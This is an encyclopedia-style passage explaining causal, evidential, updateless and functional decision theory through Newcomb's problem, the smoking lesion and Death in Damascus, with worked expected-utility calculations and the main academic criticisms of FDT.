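# Updateless and functional decision theory in Newcomb-like and bargaining problems

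## Decisions, predictors and the standard theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anyone or anything that makes choices) should choose when it is unsure what the choice will lead to. The leading theories agree about most everyday decisions. They disagree when somebody can predict what the agent will do and acts on the prediction before the agent has chosen. Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are recent theories designed with such situations in mind. Both can require an agent to choose an act that leaves it worse off than another act available at that moment, on the grounds that agents who choose this way do better overall. Most academic philosophers who have considered the matter think this is a mistake, but supporters of the two theories think rationality requires it.

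### Expected utility and dominance

A decision problem consists of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things the agent can do. States are facts outside the agent's control that bear on how things turn out, and each act in each state has an outcome. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a woman setting off on a long walk and wondering whether to carry an umbrella. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much she prefers it:

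| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If getting wet were worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and staying dry without it 8, she would rank the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

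Utility need not be money, and it need not be selfish, since a person can prefer giving money away to spending it. But dollars are convenient, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the longest statement of FDT, uses them to stand for utility throughout.

An agent can sometimes choose without using probabilities. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Neither act dominates in the table above, because each is better in one kind of weather. If the umbrella were no trouble to carry, taking it would dominate.

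Dominance is a good guide only when the states do not depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* (Weirich 2024) illustrates this with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he should not study. His argument treats passing and failing as already settled, but studying makes passing more likely. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence matters.

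### What an act brings about and what it indicates

To work out the expected utility of studying, the student needs the probability that he will pass *if* he studies. That "if" has two readings, and each gives a different decision theory.

On the first reading, used in evidential decision theory (EDT), it is an ordinary conditional probability, the share of situations in which he passes among all those in which he studies. An agent who follows EDT chooses the act with the highest expected utility given the news that the agent performs it. The second reading, used in causal decision theory (CDT), concerns the act's influence. An agent who follows CDT holds fixed the probabilities of everything the act cannot influence, and chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The student should study on either reading, since studying is both a cause of passing and a sign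 of it. But a sign need not be a cause. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, but it does nothing to bring that about.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a woman who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An onlooker who hears that she took the $1 could infer that, being sensible, she probably had a reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. The news that she took the $1 is therefore rather good. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would have been poorer.

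Suppose such a buyer is around on 1% of occasions, but on 90% of the occasions when she takes the $1. An onlooker who hears that she took it should expect her to win 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1, or about $900, which measures what the act indicates. If somebody had made her take the $1 on an occasion picked at random, her expected winnings would be 0.01 × $1,000 + 0.99 × $1, or about $11, which measures what the act causes.

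This does not yet show that EDT gives bad advice. Unlike the onlooker, the woman has looked around and seen no buyer, so her taking the $1 would be no sign of one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add what they call the cosmic ray problem. There is now a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, and would go with a net loss of $900. If she follows EDT, she takes the $1, which keeps her belief true. An agent who follows CDT ignores the correlation and takes the $100. This result is awkward for EDT, but it arises only for an agent who starts out with that odd belief. An EDT agent who expects to take the $100 will see taking the $1 as the sign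 of a ray, and will sensibly take the $100.

CDT and EDT give the same answer whenever the act is no evidence about the states. The hard cases are Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome depends on facts that the act correlates with but does not cause. The correlation usually comes from a predictor, which is someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. A friend who knows a person's habits well is a weak predictor, so predictors need not be infallible or supernatural.

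### Acts, policies and precommitments

CDT and EDT both evaluate the acts available to the agent now, given everything the agent now knows. UDT rejects this approach. One can instead evaluate a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and do so using the agent's prior, the probabilities the agent had before taking those observations into account.

The two methods can give opposite answers. The reference page on UDT at LessWrong, the discussion site where the theory began, gives an example. Alice announces that if Bob steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Bob steals something small. Going after him would leave Alice much worse off and gain her nothing, so if she considers only the acts now available to her, she should let it go.

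Suppose, though, that a theft costs Alice $100 and pursuing Bob costs her $300, and that Bob steals 90% of the time from people who let thefts go and 5% of the time from people who give chase. (These figures are also invented.) The expected cost is 0.9 × $100 = $90 for a policy of letting thefts go and 0.05 × $400 = $20 for a policy of giving chase, so pursuit is much the better policy. Once a theft has happened, though, pursuing Bob costs Alice another $300 and gains her nothing. Pursuit is the better policy only if the threat deters Bob well enough that he steals from pursuers less than 22.5% of the time. Evaluating by the prior, as in the comparison of policies, is called *updateless*, and evaluating after conditioning on what one has observed is called *updateful*.

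An updateful agent who foresees the problem can precommit by taking some step in advance that binds the later choice. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the example of a contract with a third party. A person who would gain from being certain to hand over $100 later, but who expects to refuse when the time comes, agrees to forfeit $1,000 for failing to pay. Paying then costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even someone who considers only the effects of the present act will pay.

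Followers of CDT and EDT accept precommitment if the chance to make one comes early enough. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about an agent who never had that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that precommitting takes foresight and often money, and they argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Weirich sets out the causal theorist's answer, which is that cultivating a disposition to act in a certain way may be rational even if the act itself is irrational when the time comes. Someone who failed to prepare made a mistake earlier, but must still make the best choice in the present circumstances. So the two sides can agree on every consequence of having a given disposition and still disagree about what the agent should do.

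### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

When the predictor is another agent who is also trying to choose well, decision theory overlaps with game theory. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the police hold two prisoners who care only about their own sentences. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing dominates, because it gets a prisoner no prison instead of one year if the other stays silent, and five years instead of ten if the other confesses. So both confess and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

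Both confessing is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Mutual silence is not one, because either prisoner would gain by confessing. Other games have several equilibria, and some depend on threats. If Alice is certain to chase thieves, Bob's best response is not to steal, and if Bob never steals, Alice never has to chase him, so neither has a reason to change. Game theorists commonly rule this equilibrium out by requiring that each player's strategy also be a best response at every later point the game could reach, including after Bob has stolen. They call this requirement subgame perfection, and UDT drops it.

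### Where the theories came from, and who accepts them

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first problem about a predictor in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who had devised it. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to leave behind a further $1,000 in plain view, and nothing otherwise. Taking everything dominates, yet the people who leave the $1,000 are the ones who tend to get the million. According to Weirich, Robert Stalnaker suggested resolving the problem in a 1972 letter to David Lewis by calculating expected utility with the probability that a state *would* obtain if the agent performed the act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion in 1978, distinguishing CDT from EDT and arguing that causal expected utility is the genuine kind.

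The newer theories were developed mostly outside universities. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the start of LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, to February 2009. Nesov's post on counterfactual mugging followed in March. Yudkowsky had been talking about a "timeless decision theory" but had not published it. In August, Wei Dai (2009) decided not to wait and, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, put together an alternative from ideas then current on the site. Dai considered an AI that can read its own source code and must decide what that code should output. The theory later became known as UDT. A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior beliefs, whatever it has since observed.

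Within a week, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) listed the main ideas of the rival theory, in which the agent chooses as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. A full paper on that theory came out in 2010. An agent that follows FDT, a later theory in the same line, chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares count the work of 2009 and 2010 among FDT's forerunners, along with that of several academic philosophers. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein released a first paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in March 2017, and Yudkowsky and Soares released a longer one in October. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the earlier paper three years later (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

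UDT and FDT are closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent selects policies, as in UDT. The two theories differ mainly in how the agent works out what would follow from a choice. Dai stayed closer to the methods of EDT, while Yudkowsky and Soares stayed closer to those of CDT.

Both theories have a following on LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI and supported the work on FDT, but they have very little following in academic philosophy. Weirich calls CDT the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from EDT, and gives FDT one sentence in a long survey. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) describes a long-running split between academic decision theorists and the community around LessWrong, where many take FDT very seriously. *2020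 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports the closest thing to a headcount, a poll on Newcomb's problem in which 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured leaving the $1,000 and 39% favoured taking it. Among the 48 who specialised in decision theory, the figures were 21% and 73%. Even the 21% is weak evidence of support for FDT, since EDT also gives a reason to leave the money.

Schwarz reviewed the long FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He found the paper unclear in places and poorly connected to earlier work. A deeper complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how an agent is to suppose that its decision procedure, a mathematical function, had given an output that it does not give. Schwarz also thinks that FDT's recommendations in several cases are "insane", but concedes that this is not much of an objection, because neither side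 can prove its verdict from premises that the other would accept.

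## Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion: how functional decision theory chooses

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box, A, contains $1,000, and a closed box, B, contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes (two-boxing) or only B (one-boxing). A predictor with a 99% accuracy record filled B only if it predicted that the agent would leave A behind. The predictor has now gone, and nothing the agent does will change what is in B.

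The smoking lesion problem, from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, looks much like Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000.

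In both problems, something outside the agent's influence determines whether she gets the million, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000. A CDT agent takes the $1,000 both times, so she two-boxes and smokes. An agent following the simplest form of EDT one-boxes and doesn't smoke, because two-boxing and smoking would both be bad news. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent has to treat the two problems alike. But over many rounds of both problems, agents who one-box and smoke would do best on average. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single rule that gives both of these answers.

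Yudkowsky had earlier argued that the two problems differ even by the standards of CDT. Suppose a CDT agent can bind herself to one-box before the predictor makes the prediction, and can bind herself not to smoke before any cancer develops. She will make the first commitment, because it makes the predictor much more likely to fill the box. She will decline the second, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without lowering her chance of cancer. A causal theorist can accept this, however, and reply that the difference disappears once the predictor has left. The case for FDT requires a difference that still exists when the agent chooses.

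### Subjunctive dependence

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion because the predictor works out what the agent will do and the lesion does not.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because both displays depend on the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. The systems don't need a shared history, since if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic separately, their calculators would agree too.

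Two things can be correlated without being subjunctively dependent. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. Causal dependence, however, is a kind of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

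Functional decision theory treats the agent's decision procedure as a function from her beliefs and goals to an act. A good predictor computes that function in advance, perhaps with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, its prediction is still linked to her decision, but more weakly, as with an unreliable calculator. The agent should therefore imagine that the predictor probably foresaw her two-boxing when she imagines doing it, but she has no reason to imagine a different state of her arteries when she imagines smoking.

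### The three formulas

The three theories differ in what the agent supposes when she considers an option. Write V for the utility of the outcome and E for its expected value by the agent's beliefs. For a problem in which she observes nothing before choosing, the theories tell her to pick the *a* that maximises:

- EDT: E(V | act = *a*)
- CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*))
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = *a*))

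With the EDT formula, the agent treats *a* as news and revises all her other beliefs to fit.

The "do" in the CDT formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It requires a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. To work out do(act = *a*), the agent sets the act to *a*, follows the arrows forward, and recalculates whatever she reaches, leaving everything else unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the contents of box B, so the contents stay fixed.

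The FDT formula applies the same operation to a different variable, FDT(P, G), which is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her beliefs P and her graph G. Arrows in the graph run from this output to her act and to the prediction, so both change when she supposes a different output.

The formula can be applied only if someone supplies a graph showing what subjunctively depends on what. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out these dependencies, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Schwarz's objection to supposing a different output also applies here, and is more pressing in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin.

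### The calculations

In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from one-boxing and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 from two-boxing, so she one-boxes. (The paper mistakenly prints $999,000 for the first figure at one point.) However, an EDT agent who starts out certain that she will two-box does so, because she cannot condition on one-boxing when she gives it zero probability.

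A CDT agent assigns probability *p* to the box being full, and *p* is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she two-boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she will usually find the box empty.

If an FDT agent's procedure outputs "one-box", the box is full with probability 0.99 and she expects $990,000. If it outputs "two-box", the box is full with probability 0.01 and she expects $11,000. So she one-boxes. The EDT agent reaches the same figures by treating her act as evidence about the box, whereas the FDT agent calculates them by changing one variable and following the arrows in her graph.

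An FDT agent who knows that she will one-box is 99% sure that the box is full, yet she does not change her mind at the last moment and take the other $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that changing her mind would also be an output of her decision procedure. If the procedure's output were "two-box", the predictor would probably have left the box empty. She need not believe that her choice sends any signal into the past.

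In the lesion problem, the EDT agent repeats her Newcomb calculation with refraining in place of one-boxing and survival in place of the million. She values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so she refrains. The FDT agent needs a new graph, in which an arrow runs from her procedure to her act but not to the disease. Her chance of cancer is therefore the same whether she supposes that her procedure outputs smoking or refraining. Smoking adds some value, so she smokes.

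The lesion works by making people like smoking, so an agent who knew what she liked could tell whether she had it. To keep her uncertain, Yudkowsky and Soares have to suppose that she does not know her own preferences. She considers the procedure that someone who likes smoking would run, which controls her act only if she has the lesion. If she has the lesion with probability *p*, smoking is better by *p* × $1,000.

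Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused". The EDT agent has to be ignorant of her own desires and believe that smoking is a sign of the lesion. That belief would be false if everyone followed EDT, because nobody would smoke. EDT also has a well-known reply, the "tickle defence", on which an agent who notices her craving for a cigarette already has the evidence that she has the lesion. She learns nothing more by smoking, so she may as well enjoy it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they include the case only because of its historical importance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Since the lesion was supposed to show that FDT does better than EDT, they have to make that case with other examples, such as the cosmic ray problem.

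### Irrationality, riches and dominance

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers usually leave with more money. The standard explanation, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher James Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. One can always invent a situation that does this. For example, a predictor could give a fortune to everyone who follows "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would conclude from this that the theory was correct.

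Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we already know the alphabetical rule is a bad one, because it gives terrible advice nearly everywhere else. The causal theorist cannot likewise assume that one-boxing is irrational, because that is what is in dispute. They add that the alphabet predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will choose, so anyone can get the million by predictably leaving the $1,000. The Bomb case raises the harder question of what makes a problem fair. Their reply is a good answer to the bare charge of irrationality, but it does not answer a causal theorist who has a separate reason for thinking that one-boxing is a mistake.

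The argument for one-boxing that people find most persuasive is often called "Why ain'cha rich?" If two-boxers are so rational, why do they average $11,000 when one-boxers average $990,000? Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their case on this argument because they think we should judge a theory of rational choice by how much utility its followers get.

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that whether one-boxers do better depends on what one counts. He discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent, but the point carries over. Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whether box B is full ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 against nothing). One-boxers are richer overall only because more of them faced a full box. Schwarz grants that it can make sense to count this in their favour, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its whole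 life. But then the result depends on the agent's surroundings, and an engineer whose agent would live among people who punished followers of FDT would choose some other theory.

The causal theorist's separate reason for taking both boxes is dominance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, recalls an illustration of Nozick's in which a friend sits behind the boxes and can see into B through an open back. The friend is not allowed to speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes whether B is full or empty. It seems odd to reject advice that she knows a better-informed friend would give.

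Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dominance depends on what one holds fixed. Two-boxing dominates if the prediction stays the same when the choice changes. They compare this assumption to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159 although the sum is still 7336. If one instead holds fixed the match between the choice and the prediction, switching to two boxes makes the agent worse off. Dominance can also be defined evidentially, and refusing to smoke then "dominates" smoking. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so an appeal to dominance cannot settle which theory is right.

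The argument from riches also seems to favor one side of the dispute. It compares the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers, which lets the contents of the box vary with the choice, and causal theorists say the agent should treat those contents as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to judge theories by the utility they achieve, but a causal theorist can say that this measure isn't neutral either.

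### Predictors that know very little

The predictors so far have had a good model of the agent's reasoning, but MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a predictor doesn't need one. It might know only whether the agent is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It might have seen how she behaved in the past, or have painted box A her favourite colour, knowing she will find it hard to leave behind. None of these predictors runs her decision procedure or anything like it, so to an FDT agent the link between the prediction and her choice looks like the one between two pink calculators, and she should two-box. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are of this kind, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

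Abram Demski, a supporter of FDT who commented on MacAskill's draft, suggested accepting this result and letting an agent one-box when the prediction depends on her procedure and two-box when it is only correlated with her choice. MacAskill replies that this gives up much of the theory's appeal, because the argument for one-boxing was that one-boxers get rich, and they do so whether the predictor simulates them or checks their passports.

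Demski also doubts that the link is always mere correlation. Suppose the agent is Scottish and two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her reasoning had come out differently, the reasoning of those Scots might have too. Demski thinks this change could be too small to alter the prediction.

With these stakes, though, a small change may be enough. The million is a thousand times the $1,000, so one-boxing is better if it goes with a rise of more than 0.1 percentage points in the chance that the box is full. Suppose the predictor fills the box for every Scot if most Scots one-box, and the agent has no idea how many do. Moving 10% of Scots from two-boxing to one-boxing then has roughly a one in ten chance of changing the majority. That chance is worth about $100,000 to her, so she should one-box after all. FDT's recommendation here therefore depends on how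 many other people's reasoning she should imagine changing along with her own, and nobody has a rule for deciding that.

MacAskill raises a related objection, that FDT's recommendation can switch abruptly between similar cases. In one case, a physical condition makes people likely to one-box and also, by some blind process, puts money in their boxes. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, so the agent should two-box. In another case, somebody predicts from the condition that the person will one-box, and therefore fills the box. This person is a predictor, so an FDT agent should presumably one-box. There are many cases in between, such as an assistant who fills the boxes with only a dim idea of why. MacAskill finds it implausible that at some point a tiny change in the assistant's understanding should change what it is rational to do.

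Demski answers that every theory has switches like this. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight change can reverse the recommendation. A CDT agent who is unsure what causes what will also change her choice at some exact level of confidence. But the two acts are worth almost the same at those points, so her choice hardly matters. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the FDT agent would instead jump from preferring two-boxing by $1,000 to preferring one-boxing by $979,000. Demski's answer works better if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent can be more or less confident that it exists. The advantage of one-boxing would then shrink gradually to zero before the recommendation changed.

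### A predictor that could exist

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the debate has lasted so long because people argue about a predictor they cannot picture. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which a predictor could achieve with ordinary statistics. It could group people by traits such as birthplace, whether they have studied philosophy, height and brain volume. It could then estimate how often each group one-boxes by putting a sample of people through a convincing fake of the experiment. This would be expensive and dishonest but would require no new technology.

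In one of Neal's examples there are two groups. The larger has 80% of the population, and 5% of its members one-box. The other has 20%, and 55% of them one-box. The predictor does best by filling the box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. This gives an accuracy of 77% for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The average winnings follow from those figures:

| | Share of boxes filled | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
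|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 13.9% | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Smaller group | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31% | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers do far better overall because the predictor fills the opaque box for more of them, but taking one box does not cause the predictor to fill it. Among people whose opaque box is full, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty.

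If the agent knew her group and how the predictor treated it, she would learn nothing more about the box from her choice, and even EDT would recommend two-boxing. Neal therefore assumes she lacks some of this knowledge. He also has to assume that nothing else she knows about herself, such as an unusual upbringing, makes her doubt that the predictor's accuracy applies to her. He concedes that this would be hard to guarantee with real people.

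Neal argues for two-boxing here through a series of cases, starting with the ordinary smoking lesion, where almost everyone agrees that the agent should smoke. In his modified version, everybody wants to smoke and knows the facts, but the lesion affects how people reason, so those who have it tend to conclude that they should smoke. The agent can't detect the lesion in advance from a craving, so the tickle defence no longer helps and EDT seems to recommend refraining. It also seems to recommend paying a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, although she would smoke either way. Neal thinks this is clearly irrational and that she should just smoke.

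In what Neal calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single prediction for the whole population, and fills everybody's box if most people one-box and nobody's if most people two-box. Suppose the agent knows that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If she thinks of herself as typical, her choice is evidence of what the majority does, and EDT recommends one-boxing. But the argument from riches fails completely here, because everyone has the same amount in box B, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

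Neal's last case is the predictor who sorts people into groups. The agent's choice and the prediction now have many common causes, which might include her schooling, religion and reading. Neal argues that if she knew exactly what these causes were, she should take both boxes, just as she should smoke. Since this holds whatever the causes are, she should also take both when she does not know them. He suspects that people one-box partly because they find it hard to reason about so many possibilities. He cites a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, and the stakes were only about a dollar.

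An evidential theorist can reject the last step. It assumes that if an act would be best whatever the agent learned, it is best before she learns it, and evidential theorists deny this when the choice is itself evidence about what she would learn. An FDT agent has less reason to object, because she will also two-box if the predictor's records do not depend on her procedure. Neal's series is therefore a stronger argument against EDT than against FDT, although it does count against anyone drawn to FDT by the thought that one-boxers get rich.

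Neal's verdict changes when the predictor is almost never wrong. He thinks such accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail, and that the simulation would itself be conscious. The agent then cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing gets the real person $1,000,000. At even odds, one-boxing causes an expected net gain of $499,500. Neal therefore concludes that a CDT agent should one-box in this case, provided that she would care about the real person if she were the simulation.

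This brings CDT and FDT much closer. They still disagree about a predictor who models the agent accurately without creating a conscious copy of her. Neal would treat that predictor like the one who sorts people into groups, and would two-box. An FDT agent would one-box, because she considers only whether the predictor computes the same function as she does.

### Measuring how well a theory does

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives one formal answer to Schwarz's complaint that "doing better" depends on the measure. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and scores each theory by the average utility people would then receive. This score is E(U(*d*)), where U(*d*) is the utility a person would have if someone set her decision theory to *d*.

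Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, in which an agent chooses the act that would have the best effects for her in particular. He defines CDT as choosing the act that would have the best effects on average in the population. In an invented example, smoking would be good for 70% of people and bad for the other 30%. If everyone followed CDT as he defines it, they would all smoke, and 30% would regret it. If everyone followed personal decision theory, only the 70% who benefit would smoke.

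Sjölander proves that personal decision theory has the highest score of any theory, assuming that people's beliefs about the relevant effects are correct and that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through the act she chooses. The first assumption makes this result less surprising, since it means that followers of the theory know exactly what each act would bring them. Many philosophers would also say that CDT was always about the agent's own situation, and Sjölander suspects that some of them have understood it that way.

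Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption. If the predictor can detect which theory a person follows, the theory affects both what is in the box and what the person takes. Sjölander supposes that CDT and personal decision theory both lead people to two-box, and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to lead them to one-box. Switching the population from EDT to CDT then gains each person the small prize, but it also makes the predictor more likely to expect two-boxing, which lowers each person's chance of the large prize. CDT has the higher score only if this drop in probability is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one.

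With the usual prizes, the limit is 0.001. A predictor who can tell which theory people follow, and is right 99% of the time, raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.99, so EDT wins easily. A predictor who knows only people's age, sex and schooling would not notice the switch, so the boxes would contain the same as before and everyone would be $1,000 better off under CDT.

Sjölander does not score FDT, but he assumes that theories which lead everybody to the same choice also lead to the same predictions, so FDT would score the same as EDT wherever it recommends one-boxing. FDT could also do well against both kinds of predictor if its followers could tell them apart, since they would one-box when the prediction depends on how they decide and two-box when it does not. A causal theorist can accept all of this and still two-box, because the agent in front of the boxes chooses after the predictor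 has examined them, whereas the policy-maker chooses a theory for people beforehand.

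## Death in Damascus: a predictor that punishes either choice

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent can settle on a choice, because two-boxing looks better by $1,000 whatever she thinks is in the opaque box. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper described a problem in which settling on either choice makes the other look better. They adapted it from an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus, flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting for him there.

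In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death works from an appointment book that lists people, days and places, based on perfect predictions of where each person will be. Death goes to the listed place on the listed day, and the person dies if she is there. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She values survival at $1,000,000. Staying in Damascus costs nothing, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, since most people would rather spend their last night with their families than traveling.

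| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Since Death is never wrong, the agent will die whether she stays or flees. She gets $0 if she stays and −$1,000 if she flees. EDT recommends staying because fleeing would be a sure sign that Death will be in Aleppo. An FDT agent also stays, because when she supposes that her decision procedure outputs "flee", she supposes that the book says "Aleppo" too.

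### Why a CDT agent cannot settle

A CDT agent treats Death's destination as fixed, like the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem. If she expects to stay, she believes that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing seems to be the way to save her life. Once she expects to flee, she believes that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Gibbard and Harper wrote of the doomed man that "thinking he will do one is reason for doing the other." Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this holds only if he imagines his decision changing while the prediction stays the same.

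An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who supposes she has decided on it. For a CDT agent, neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable. She could keep revising her plans until Death arrived, or give up and act on whatever she then believed. She could also ride to Aleppo while deluding herself that she had chosen Damascus. Causal theorists have a more defensible proposal, in which she settles on beliefs that make the two cities look equally good.

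The proposal relies on Skyrms's model of deliberation. Levinstein and Soares illustrate it with smaller sums, where life is worth $1,000 and the journey costs $1. Suppose the agent starts 90% confident that she will stay, and therefore 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. Noticing this makes her more confident that she will flee, which in turn makes her more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. If she revises her beliefs gradually, she reaches a point where she has no reason to revise them further.

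With the original sums, let *p* be her probability that she will stay, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. The two acts are worth:

- Staying: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000
- Fleeing: *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The two acts have equal expected value when $2,000,000 × *p* = $1,001,000, so *p* = 0.5005. At equilibrium she is 50.05% confident that she will stay in Damascus rather than flee to Aleppo, and each act looks worth $499,500. She has to think Death slightly more likely to be in Damascus, because otherwise the cost of the journey would make staying look better.

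Causal theorists disagree about why she should be in this state. James Joyce argues that before she acts, she must use all the relevant information she can get without giving anything up, including her latest assessment of her options. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. On his account, an ideally rational agent is in equilibrium all along, and acting on her equilibrium beliefs means performing a mixture of the two acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that Arntzenius's account miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

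Equilibrium beliefs do not determine which city the agent should choose. Joyce thinks either is permissible. Levinstein and Soares assume she tosses a mental coin weighted to match her beliefs, because someone who faced many such problems and was 50.05% confident of staying each time ought to stay about 50.05% of the time. Death can predict the mental coin, so she dies in whichever city she chooses. She also pays for the journey 49.95% of the time, at an average cost of $499.50, which an FDT agent would have saved.

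### A coin that Death cannot predict

The loss of about $500 is a weak objection to CDT when the agent is certain to die anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares add a more serious one by offering her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it, but not how it will land, so she has a 50% chance of avoiding him if she uses the toss to choose her city.

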